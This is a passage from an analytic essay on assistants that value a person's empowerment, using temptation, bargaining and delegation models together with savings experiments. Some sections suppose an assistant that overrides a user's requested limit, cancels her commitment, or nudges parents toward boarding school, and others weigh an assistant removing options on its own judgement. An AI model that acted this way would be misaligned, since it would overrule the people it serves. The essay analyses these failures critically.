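because whatever is best in A is also available in B. Multiplying both sides by p(g), which is never negative, and adding up over all goals preserves the inequality. Therefore V(B) ≥ V(A).

The proof uses only one fact about the probabilities, that none is negative, so it holds for a diffuse prior, for a posterior that puts everything on one goal, and for anything in between. An assistant that uses this formula could watch the diner for years and never conclude that {salad} is better than {salad, burger}. The closest it can get to her own ranking is to value the two menus equally, which it does once it is certain that she wants salad.

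Adding the craving to the list of possible goals makes the mistake worse. Suppose she eats a burger one day in five when one is available. An assistant that treats her choices as evidence of her goals gives "burger" a probability of 0.2. If the wanted meal is worth 1, the assistant values the menu {salad} at 0.8 and a menu with both meals at 1, so it books the restaurant with burgers.

The burger adds one bit of empowerment, so a positive weight λ pushes the assistant towards the restaurant the diner asked it to avoid. If λ is zero, an assistant that knows her goal is indifferent to which restaurant it books. Only a negative λ makes it book the one she wants. Making a positive λ smaller therefore cannot correct the error, because the sign is wrong.

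The proof still relies on the two assumptions behind Kreps's formula, that she picks the best item for her goal and that an item's reward doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. A larger menu can hurt her when either assumption fails.

### An option that changes what people choose

A canteen serves ten dishes, and everyone who wants one of them gets it, so each dish has an attainment probability of 1 and the sum is 10. The canteen then adds a burger, and people who want any of the original dishes end up eating the burger 20% of the time. Each of the ten original probabilities falls to 0.8. The goal of eating a burger, which was impossible before, now has an attainment probability of 1. The new sum is 10 × 0.8 + 1 = 9.

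The number of options rises from 10 to 11, and empowerment from 3.32 to 3.46 bits. If the eleven goals are equally likely, the average chance of success falls from 91% to 82%. The weight on empowerment, λ, would have to be about −0.66 per bit to match that loss.

Heitzig and Potham's power measure can capture this loss because it uses a model of how people actually behave. With ζ = 1 and a model that includes the temptation, power falls from log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) to log₂ 9 (3.17 bits).

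Effective empowerment also depends on actual behaviour, but it can still move in the wrong direction. A diner who can order only salad has an effective empowerment of zero. If a burger becomes available and she gives in one day in five, the figure rises to 0.72 bits, entirely because of her lapses.

### An option that is costly to resist

The extra option can do harm even if the person never takes it. Gul and Pesendorfer use two numbers for each item. The first, u, is how much the person values the item when nothing else is available, and the second, v, is how strongly it tempts them when the time comes to choose. They value a menu at

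max(u + v) − max v,

where each maximum runs over the items on the menu. At lunchtime the person picks the item with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the chosen item is the cost of self-control.

Let salad have u = 4 and v = 0, and let the burger have u = 1 and v = 2. Salad alone is worth 4 − 0 = 4, and the burger alone is worth 3 − 2 = 1. When both are available, u + v is 4 for salad and 3 for the burger, so the diner still eats salad. But resisting the burger lowers the menu's value by 2, so the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2.

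If the burger becomes more tempting, she eventually gives in:

| Burger's temptation, v | What she eats | Value of {salad, burger} | Loss compared with salad alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salad | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | Salad | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Salad | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Either | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Burger | 1 | 3 |

The burger adds one bit of empowerment in every row. In the row where v is 2, the diner also reaches her goal every time, so counting her successes wouldn't reveal the problem. Heitzig and Potham's power measure would rise from 0 to 1 bit, since she could now reach either meal reliably. Watching what she eats wouldn't help the assistant either, because her choices depend only on the sum u + v, which doesn't show how much of the burger's appeal is a temptation she would rather avoid.

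Whether removing the burger makes her better off depends on how her preferences are modelled. In an older model by the economist Robert Strotz, a person's preferences change between planning and choosing. The lunchtime craving is then as much hers as the morning plan, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement, because the later self loses something. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences stay the same throughout, and she is better off without the burger. An assistant can't tell which model fits by counting her options, and in either case she asks in the morning for the shorter menu.

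### An option that weakens a bargaining position

Even a person who faces no temptation and makes no mistakes can gain by giving up an option, because other people respond to what that person can do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

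Suppose two truck drivers each choose whether to back up or drive on. A driver scores 1 if only the other backs up, −1 if only that driver backs up, 0 if both do and −10 if neither does. If the drivers are in identical positions and decide at the same time, the balanced outcome is for each to drive on with probability 0.1. Driving on then scores 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 on average, the same as backing up, so neither driver can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

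Now one driver visibly disables their own reverse gear. The other driver now scores −1 by backing up or −10 by driving on, so they back up. The first driver's score rises from −0.1 to 1, while their empowerment falls from one bit to zero. Schelling wrote that "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and here the ability to reverse gave the other driver a reason to hold out, while reversing was worth nothing in itself.

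His other main example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer loses $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who understands this can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

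Both bindings work only if the other side knows about them. If the other truck driver doesn't know about the broken gear, they still drive on with probability 0.1, and the first driver's average score stays at −0.1. The bindings also have to be hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

An assistant with a positive λ could therefore do damage without acting. If the other driver knows that the assistant would repair the gear at the last moment, they have no reason to back up. Likewise, a house seller has no reason to concede if they know that the buyer's assistant favours open options and can cancel the bet.

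### Tastes with a negative sign

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, dropped Kreps's requirement that a larger menu is always at least as good. They suggest that flexibility might be undesirable because it can weaken a strategic position or bring temptation, and because a longer menu can be harder to analyse. Their alternative keeps possible future tastes but allows some of them to lower a menu's value.

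The simplest version appears in a later paper by the same economists. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, write the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ max over x in A of w_i(x) − Σ max over x in A of v_j(x).

Each w_i is a future taste that the person is glad to satisfy. Each v_j is one they would rather leave unsatisfied, so a menu loses value when it contains an option that scores highly on that taste. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is the case with one taste of each kind. For the diner, w is 4 for salad and 3 for the burger, while v is 0 for salad and 2 for the burger, so the menu with both is again worth 4 − 2 = 2.

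The assistant cannot absorb the negative terms into its prior, because a probability can't be negative. According to the 2009 paper, a person's ranking of menus that fits the formula also fits a version without negative terms if and only if larger menus are always at least as good as smaller ones. A single commitment preference therefore requires a negative term.

Representing a person's wish for fewer options may take more than one negative taste. In an example from the 2009 paper, a dieter prefers broccoli alone to broccoli with either chocolate cake or potato chips, and likes a menu with all three least. Empowerment ranks these menus in the opposite order, with 0 bits for broccoli alone, 1 bit for broccoli with either snack and 1.58 bits for all three. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can't produce the dieter's ranking, because in their model only the most tempting item on a menu matters.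 Once the more tempting snack is available, adding the other should do no further harm. A separate negative taste for each snack does produce the ranking. If broccoli is worth 4 and each available snack subtracts 1, broccoli alone is worth 4, broccoli with either snack is worth 3, and all three together are worth 2.

In Kreps's original setting, an assistant couldn't be sure which tastes to count negatively even if it knew how the person ranked every menu. The 2001 paper gives an example of a ranking that fits two formulas, one that counts a particular taste positively and another that counts it negatively. The ambiguity disappears if menus can also contain gambles, such as a coin toss between salad and a burger, and if mixing two menus with the same third menu never changes their order. Under these conditions, each taste either always adds value or always subtracts it, and the person's ranking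 determines which.

As in Kreps's setting, the ranking doesn't determine how likely each taste is. It also doesn't prove that temptation is the cause, since other motives could lead to the same behaviour, as Dekel and colleagues stressed in 2009. The cause doesn't matter much for the booking, because the diner is better off without the burger whatever her reason for avoiding it.

Reversing the sign of λ for everything would not solve the problem. A diner may want the burger gone and still be glad of a choice between salad and soup, although adding either the burger or the soup to a menu with only salad increases empowerment by one bit. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that simply changing the sign would make its assistant minimise a person's empowerment, and suggests that somebody might use this to handicap political opponents.

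### Why random mistakes are a different problem

Long menus can also hurt people who simply make more mistakes when there is more to choose from. This is the reason for the limit of about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items that Heitzig and Potham's robot places on a menu for a Boltzmann-rational person. Someone who picks the wanted item from *k* items with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1) has a power of

log₂ *k* + ζ log₂ (e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1)).

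Adding an item raises the first term because it puts more goals within reach, but lowers the second because it makes each goal harder to attain. The two effects balance at the robot's limit.

By contrast, a robot that maximises ordinary empowerment offers as many items as it can.

The limit behaves differently from temptation, even though it looks like a case for commitment. It rises quickly as people choose more carefully, reaching about 147 items at β = 5 if ζ is 2. There is no limit if ζ is 1, because the sum of the attainment probabilities always rises with *k*. At β = 2 the sum goes from 4.51 with ten items to 4.67 with eleven, whereas the burger in the canteen lowered it from 10 to 9. Random mistakes spread evenly over the menu, so a new item takes only a small share of choices from the others, and the people who want that item gain more than everyone else loses.

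The formula also gives only the number of items the robot should offer. If that number is six, for example, the robot could drop either the salad or the burger to reach it, and both menus would satisfy the formula equally well.

Random mistakes can justify removing a particular item when the assistant already knows the goal. If the diner certainly wants salad and has a β of 2, adding the burger lowers her chance of getting salad from 100% to 88%. But a request for confirmation would catch most of these slips, whereas someone with a strong craving would confirm the burger order. A higher β also wouldn't help the diner who loses 2 units of utility by resisting the burger, because she already makes the right choice every time.

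### Is the power to bind oneself just another option?

A defender of option preservation can reply that the diner wants an additional option, the power to rule out the burger in advance, rather than fewer options. On this view, an assistant that values her options should give her that power.

In the morning, she chooses between menus. If she can book either restaurant, she can have {salad}, worth 4, or {salad, burger}, worth 2. If only the restaurant with burgers takes bookings, she gets 2. Being able to commit to the salad-only menu is therefore worth 2, and having more options in the morning does her no harm. This is a good argument for offering the booking, and it is consistent with leaving decisions to the person.

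Offering the salad-only restaurant is a weaker argument for empowerment. If the outcomes are salad and burger, the diner has one bit of empowerment with or without that restaurant, because she could already reach both meals. The assistant therefore earns no bonus for offering her the booking. A finer description could count salad at each restaurant as a different outcome, but then a choice between two identical burger restaurants would also earn a bonus.

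Even the power to bind oneself can be harmful when other people have it too. If both truck drivers disable their reverse gears before either sees what the other has done, each scores −10. Schelling describes bargainers who send each other binding final offers by post. If the letters cross, both are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no sale.

### Goals that include the menu

Another reply is that the diner's goal was described badly. She wants to eat salad without a burger within reach, and this can be an outcome like any other. Suppose she values salad with no burger available at 4, salad with a burger available at 2, and a burger at 1. The assistant can put this goal on its list, raise the goal's probability when she asks for the booking, and then make the booking because doing so has a higher estimated reward.

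This works and makes the assistant better at inferring what she wants, but it also removes the reason for valuing longer menus. The proof that adding an item can't hurt relied on the larger menu containing everything in the smaller one. Under the new description, adding the burger replaces "salad with no burger available" with two different outcomes. Neither menu's set of outcomes contains the other's, so the inequality no longer applies. Any ranking of menus is now possible, since each menu can have its own rewards.

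A diffuse prior over the new outcomes would still favour the burger restaurant. It offers two of the three, so it would satisfy the person with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the salad-only restaurant. That result comes from counting descriptions of outcomes, as it did with the corridor and its nine positions. The list of outcomes also gets long, since ten dishes can form 1,023 menus and 5,120 combinations of a menu and a dish chosen from it.

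Heitzig and Potham come close to using such a list in an appendix, where they consider treating every situation that could still arise as a possible goal. When situations branch like a tree, each one includes the choices that led to it, so salad at one restaurant and salad at the other count separately. If every step is reliable and delay doesn't matter, a person's power is then the logarithm of the number of situations that could still arise, counting the present one.

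For the diner, this gives the following results:

| Situation | Situations counted | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, only the burger restaurant takes bookings | 4 | 2 bits |
| Morning, both restaurants take bookings | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| At the burger restaurant | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| At the salad-only restaurant | 2 | 1 bit |

The measure does reward the assistant for making the salad-only booking possible, as it should according to both replies. But once the diner has to go to one restaurant or the other, she has more power at the one with burgers. An assistant that maximises her power at lunch would want her to be able to bind herself but would prefer that she didn't.

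### What happens after the binding

The conflict gets worse when the binding lasts. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up effective empowerment now and at every later step, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the diner can sign up for a lunch service that delivers only salad, and that without it she eats a burger one day in five. If only the day's lunch counts as the later state, each lunch with an open menu contributes 0.72 bits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, these add up to about 72 bits. The one-time choice of whether to sign up contributes at most one bit.

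An assistant that maximises this sum has a reason to steer her away from the service. After she has signed up, it also has a reason to cancel, since every day with the burger back on the menu adds to its score. Her power to bind herself was valuable on the morning she used it, but the objective counts only the present and the future. If she always resisted the burger, her effective empowerment would be zero with or without it, and the assistant would be indifferent even though resisting made her worse off by 2 at every lunch.

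Looking further ahead does give the right answer when giving in to the temptation would destroy later options. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to withhold the means of self-harm if it thinks the person is likely to use them, because the harm would reduce the person's power later. The same reasoning would favour locking away the savings of someone likely to gamble them. In both cases the robot protects the person's future options, which happens to coincide with what the person wants. When a person wants something that closes off options, looking further ahead leads the robot to work against that wish.

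Myers and colleagues give an example of this when discussing the risks of their method. A family that has a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, yet nobody wants an assistant that makes it harder for families to have children. Suppose a couple are equally likely to choose any of 16 destinations each year, and only four of these would suit them with a child. Having a child reduces their annual choice of holiday from 4 bits to 2. Over 18 years, at a discount rate of 0.95 per year, the loss is about 24 bits. The decision whether to have a child adds at most one bit in the year they make it.

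Unlike the diner, the couple would have liked to keep the other twelve destinations, but they give them up for something they want more. A positive λ has the right sign for the holidays, and an assistant that knows they want a child can avoid opposing that choice by reducing λ almost to zero. An assistant with a large fixed λ would advise against having the child. After the birth, it would still have an incentive to increase the couple's options, because each year with four destinations scores two bits less than a year with sixteen. It could recover some of those bits by finding a good babysitter, but also by persuading the parents to send the child to boarding school.

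## What should an assistant do when a person is both uncertain and tempted?

The diner who asks for a restaurant without burgers knows what she wants for lunch, but other people who limit their own choices are often less certain what they will want. Someone who locks away savings may fall ill and need the money, and someone who blocks social media in the evening may need it to reach a friend. An assistant serving them has a reason to keep the option available, because they may need it, and a reason to remove it, because it tempts them.

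### Weighing need against temptation

Suppose the diner does heavy physical work on some mornings, and a burger really is the better lunch for her afterwards. This happens with probability q, and on those days the burger is better than salad by G. On all other days salad is better by L, but if a burger is available she gives in with probability t. Adding the burger to a menu of salad therefore changes its expected value by

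qG − (1 − q)tL.

Keeping the burger available is worthwhile only when qG exceeds (1 − q)tL. If G and L are both 1 and she gives in on half of ordinary days, q must be above 1/3. If she gives in on only one ordinary day in five, q must be above 1/6.

As the assistant becomes sure that she doesn't need the burger, q approaches zero and the value of keeping the burger available approaches −tL, which is −0.5 in this example. Better inference can therefore make the weight on her empowerment negative.

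An assistant that could also order for her would compare the open menu with the best single meal it could choose. With one bit of empowerment at stake, the difference in value is the correct λ:

| Probability that she needs the burger | Correct λ if she is never tempted | Correct λ if she gives in half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.485 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
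| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The middle column follows the earlier rule, λ = 1 − *p*, which is symmetrical because it depends only on the assistant's confidence. The assistant is equally confident when q is 0.1 and when it is 0.9, but if the person is tempted, the correct weight is negative in one case and positive in the other. A designer therefore can't set λ for a tempted person from the entropy of the posterior alone.

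The model leaves out the effort of resisting. If the diner never gives in but loses 0.2 on every ordinary day when she has to resist, keeping the burger available benefits her overall only when q is above 1/6.

### Removing part of an option

An assistant can only keep a burger on the menu or remove it, but with money or screen time, it can remove some amounts and leave the rest. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out which amounts a person should rule out in advance.

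In their model, someone divides a sum of money between spending now, *c*, and saving for later, *s*. Before spending, they learn how much they need the money now. This need, θ (the Greek letter theta), averages 1, and nobody else can observe it. Judged in advance, the result is worth

θU(c) + W(s),

where U and W give the value of spending and of savings. When the time comes, the person instead maximises θU(c) + δW(s). The number δ (the Greek letter delta) is at most 1, and a lower δ means a stronger temptation to spend.

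A person who faces no temptation should keep every option open. A person who knows in advance what they will need should fix the amount. The problem is hard only when the person expects both to learn something and to be tempted.

The solution uses the fact that a tempted person with need θ chooses exactly as an untempted person with need θ/δ would. Suppose need is either 0.8 or 1.2, and δ is 0.6. Even when need is low, the person spends as if it were 1.33, which is above the highest possible need. Amador and colleagues prove that when δ is below the ratio of the low need to the high one, here 2/3, the person should allow themselves only one amount. When δ is above 2/3, they should allow themselves a smaller and a larger amount. If δ is close enough to 1, they can get the ideal amount in both cases, because someone with a low need will still prefer the smaller amount.

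When need can take any value in a range, the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. Near the top of the range, θ/δ is higher than any possible need, so no circumstance could justify what the person would choose. Letting them choose there has no benefit, and the minimum removes that freedom. It also binds some people with slightly lower needs. The cut-off θ* satisfies

θ*/δ = average need among people with θ ≥ θ*.

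Everyone with a need above θ* saves exactly the minimum, which is the amount judged in advance to be best for the average person in that group.

For example, suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the person has 100 to divide, and U and W are both logarithms. An untempted person would save 50 with an average need and 40 with the highest need. For tempted people, the formula gives:

| δ | Minimum savings | Share of people who would otherwise save less |
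|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 48.3 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100% |

As temptation grows, the minimum rises until it leaves no useful choice.

A minimum is the whole solution if and only if

(1 − δ)θf(θ) + F(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards the cut-off. Here f(θ) is the density of people with need θ, and F(θ) is the share with a need of θ or less. The condition holds in the example, and it fails when the density drops too steeply. To see why the slope matters, imagine removing a block of spending levels from the middle of the permitted range. People who would have chosen one of them move to an end of the block. Judged in advance, those who move down gain and those who move up lose. If the density falls steeply, most of them start near the lower end and move down, so the gap is an improvement.

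When the condition fails, the best plan may include options that waste money. Ambrus and Egorov used the same model to show that penalties for early withdrawal, which are common in retirement accounts, can be part of the best contract.

An assistant can't use empowerment to make this choice. If the person can spend any whole amount from 1 to 100, a cap of 55 removes 45 options and lowers their empowerment by 0.86 bits. Removing the 45 smallest amounts would lower it just as much and would force them to spend at least 46.

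### Discretion, information and bias

Firms face a similar problem when a manager knows more than the chief executive but wants to take bigger risks. The chief executive can't observe what the manager knows, and so limits the decisions the manager can make. The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of this problem, known as delegation, in 1977. He found that the manager should get more freedom when they are better informed (the Uncertainty Principle) and when their preferences are closer to the chief executive's (the Ally Principle), as Semenov (2012) explains in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*.

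Holmström's standard example, which Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe, shows both effects. The best decision for the chief executive is a number that only the manager knows, and the manager always prefers a number higher by *b*. Both lose the square of the distance from their ideal. Suppose the chief executive knows only that the best number lies somewhere in a range of width *w*, with all values equally likely. The best rule is again a cap, equal to the average best number in the cases where the cap binds. This puts the cap *b* below the top of the range. The manager never wants a number less than *b* above the bottom, so the range they actually use has width

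w − 2b.

With a bias of 1, the manager can choose from a range of 8 when the chief executive's uncertainty spans 10, and from a range of 2 when it spans 4. When it spans only 2, the manager has no freedom.

For an assistant, *w* is what the person will know when they choose that the assistant won't, and *b* is the pull of temptation. If the assistant can see from the diner's calendar that she spent the morning at a desk, *w* shrinks, so it should leave her less choice if she is tempted. When she isn't tempted, *b* is zero and the assistant can leave every option open at no loss.

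Both principles have exceptions. Semenov shows that if the manager may turn out to know nothing, a medium bias can justify a wider range of permitted decisions than a fully informed manager would get. Anesi and Seidmann find that when there are only a few possible situations, a slightly larger bias usually shifts the permitted decisions upwards without reducing their number.

An assistant also won't know exactly how tempted a person is. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, study a chief executive who doesn't know a manager's preferences and wants the best worst-case result. They find that this ignorance can justify giving the manager more freedom, even to make decisions that would never be best for the chief executive. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* considers when to offer different managers different terms. If the chief executive is sufficiently averse to extreme outcomes,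 the same cap on every manager's decisions is best. Otherwise, it is better to let each manager choose between a plain cap and a rule that permits more extreme decisions but forbids some in between.

### How many people want fewer options?

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers designed a savings account that clients could not withdraw from until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its only special feature. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one.

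After a year, the average savings of clients assigned to receive the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a difference equal to 81% of what they had held at the start. Their average gain was not statistically significant when compared with a group who had been visited and encouraged to save in their existing accounts, but they were 6.4 percentage points more likely than that group to have raised their savings by at least a fifth.

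Opening the account is weak evidence that a person will keep wanting the restriction. Half of the people who opened one deposited nothing beyond the opening minimum of 100 pesos, so only about one in seven people offered the account went on to use it. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open one, but the same pattern made no clear difference among men.

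Temptation may not have been the only motive. *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, by the same researchers, reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power at home to spend more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. An account that nobody can open early also protects savings from relatives, so these women might want the restriction even if they were never tempted to spend the money themselves.

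Some take-up of commitment contracts is noise. Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members contracts that rewarded them for going more often and others that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. The same struggle with temptation can't explain both choices. Some people may accept such offers because they misjudge them or like to agree.

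A laboratory experiment can separate the motives better. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) gave participants a tedious, paid attention task. The temptation was to give up some of their pay to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Participants first ranked three situations: having no access to the story, choosing whether to read it, and receiving it for certain. A random procedure then decided which situation each person got, so some who preferred no access still faced the choice.

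Between 23% and 36% of participants, depending on how strictly one classifies them, ranked no access first, the choice second and the story last. This ranking fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which a person expects to resist but would rather not have to. People who expect to give in half the time could rank the options the same way, so Toussaert also asked participants what they expected to do. Almost all of those who gave this ranking expected to resist, and only one of them read the story when given the choice, compared with more than 20% of the other participants. Only 2.5% of participants gave the ranking expected of someone who wants a restriction because they are certain to give in.

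For most people who wanted the restriction, then, t was close to zero and the harm came from the effort of resisting. An assistant that counted only lapses would miss this harm. The 23–36% range applies to one mild temptation in a laboratory, so a designer can't use it to estimate how many people want a limit on spending or drinking.

J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations of 21 savings products with restrictions and concluded that no single design suits everyone. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine account, with fixed instalments and a default penalty that clients set themselves. Offering the account led to a large average increase in bank savings, but the study also examines whether people are good at choosing the right contract. Average savings can rise even when some clients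 lose money by defaulting and paying the penalty they set.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant could keep every option open, remove options on its own judgement, ask the person, or honour limits that the person requests. The diner's case shows how these compare. As before, G and L are 1 and she gives in on half of the ordinary days when a burger is available. The other numbers below are made up for illustration.

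If the assistant acts on its own judgement, it correctly identifies which kind of day it is 80% of the time, and it removes the burger when it thinks she doesn't need it. If it asks her instead, it asks every time she orders a burger. The question annoys her slightly, which reduces her gain by 0.05, and half the time she admits to a craving and then eats salad. If she has requested a limit, burgers are unavailable until an hour after she tells the assistant to lift it. On days when she needs a burger, the wait reduces her gain from 1 to 0.7. On ordinary days, one craving in ten lasts longer than the hour.

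| Policy | Burger needed on 10% of days | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the burger available | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Remove it permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it on the assistant's judgement | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Ask whenever she orders it | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Honour a limit with an hour's delay | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The figures show the average gain or loss per day compared with always having salad.

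The delay works because cravings fade faster than needs. With these numbers, it beats keeping the burger available if she needs one on fewer than 60% of days. A delay would work badly for savings if she had to pay a hospital today. Ashraf and colleagues dealt with this by letting clients withdraw early if they brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or proof that they were moving away. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions.

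Those exceptions combine a limit with a request for evidence from the client. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* shows that this combination is the best policy when checking is easy enough. The person can choose freely up to a threshold and can go beyond it by proving the need. An assistant that already has access to someone's calendar or bills could check easily, though the person may not want it to look.

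If an assistant asks a question and has no evidence to check the answer against, it relies on the person to be honest during a craving. The question's wording can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people judge the same medical treatment more favourably when it is described by its survival rate rather than its death rate. The same diner could likewise give different answers to "Do you need this today?" and "Do you want to break your rule?"

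An assistant that removes options on its own judgement also loses evidence about what the person wants. Once it has removed the burger, it can't see whether she would have ordered it after a hard morning's work. If its estimate of q is too low, it will keep removing the burger and get little evidence of the mistake. If it instead sets a limit that she can lift, it can see how often she lifts it and whether she is glad afterwards.

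Accepting a limit is useful evidence that a person is tempted, but not proof. Suppose 30% of users are strongly tempted, and 80% of them would accept a limit if the assistant offered one, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 77% of the people who accept are strongly tempted, and the other 23% have a limit they don't need. An unneeded limit does little harm if they can lift it after an hour, but a year-long lock on their savings could do a lot.

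### The case against paternalism

A more accurate assistant could reverse these results. If it identified the kind of day correctly 95% of the time, removing the burger on its own judgement would score 0.07, 0.27 and 0.76, higher than every other policy in the table. On expected reward alone, a sufficiently accurate assistant should decide whether to remove the burger without waiting for the diner to ask.

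Opponents of paternalism can reply that the assistant is unlikely to be that accurate. It would have to know what kind of day she is having, how often she gives in, and how much she minds. The assistant can learn little about the last two from her choices, since a burger eaten from need looks the same as one eaten from craving. This objection is sound for now, but it gets weaker as assistants improve.

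Another objection applies even if the assistant is perfectly accurate. Besides the instrumental and demonstrative value of choice, Scanlon describes a symbolic value. When people normally make a certain kind of decision for themselves, taking that decision away from someone marks them as incompetent. An adult whose assistant quietly hides the burgers can object on this ground even if she would have regretted eating one.

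The mathematics can't resolve that complaint, because it doesn't distinguish a person who limits herself from someone else who limits her. Amador and colleagues show this by applying the same equations to a parent and child who disagree about schooling, with leisure in place of spending and minimum schooling in place of minimum savings. The same calculation could support an assistant that disapproves of its user's reading or religion, because the size of L always reflects the judgement of whoever sets the limit.

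Honouring the diner's request avoids this problem, because she herself decided in the morning that burgers on ordinary days are a loss. An assistant that booked the burger restaurant anyway, to preserve her options, would be overruling her, so keeping every option open is not neutral when someone has asked to have one removed.

The difficulty returns at lunchtime, when she tells the assistant to forget the limit, because both instructions come from her. If her lunchtime self has authority, giving in is no loss, and the assistant should always keep the burger available.

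There are reasons to favor each self. In the morning she is calm and thinking about all her lunches instead of just one. At lunchtime she knows things she didn't know in the morning, such as how hard she has worked, and she is the one who has to eat the salad. She may also have changed her mind for good. It would be odd for a decision she made years ago, when she had different values, to bind her simply because it came first.

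The assistant can often find out which of these has happened. Kanwal and Tran describe a common pattern in which people plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far away, then switch to the earlier one as it gets close. So the assistant could ask the diner at lunchtime what she would like for lunch next week. If she still wants salad next week, her general preference hasn't changed, and either a craving or that morning's work explains the order. If she wants burgers next week too, her goal has probably changed and the limit should no longer apply.

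A delay applies a similar test without asking her to explain herself, since she gets what she wants only if she still wants it after the wait. The results from the Philippine accounts are consistent with people endorsing their earlier decisions. Of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date within a year, clients left the money in 109, although they were free to withdraw it. But many accounts held only the opening deposit, so some clients may just not have bothered to collect it.

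Most of the people who wanted a restriction in Toussaert's experiment faced no such conflict. They planned not to read the story and didn't read it when they could, so a limit would have spared them effort without overruling any later choice. Which self should have authority matters for people who do give in, and the length of the delay determines how much say each self gets. An hour may be enough for a craving for a burger to pass, but a year's delay would hold the diner to her old decision long after she had stopped agreeing with it.
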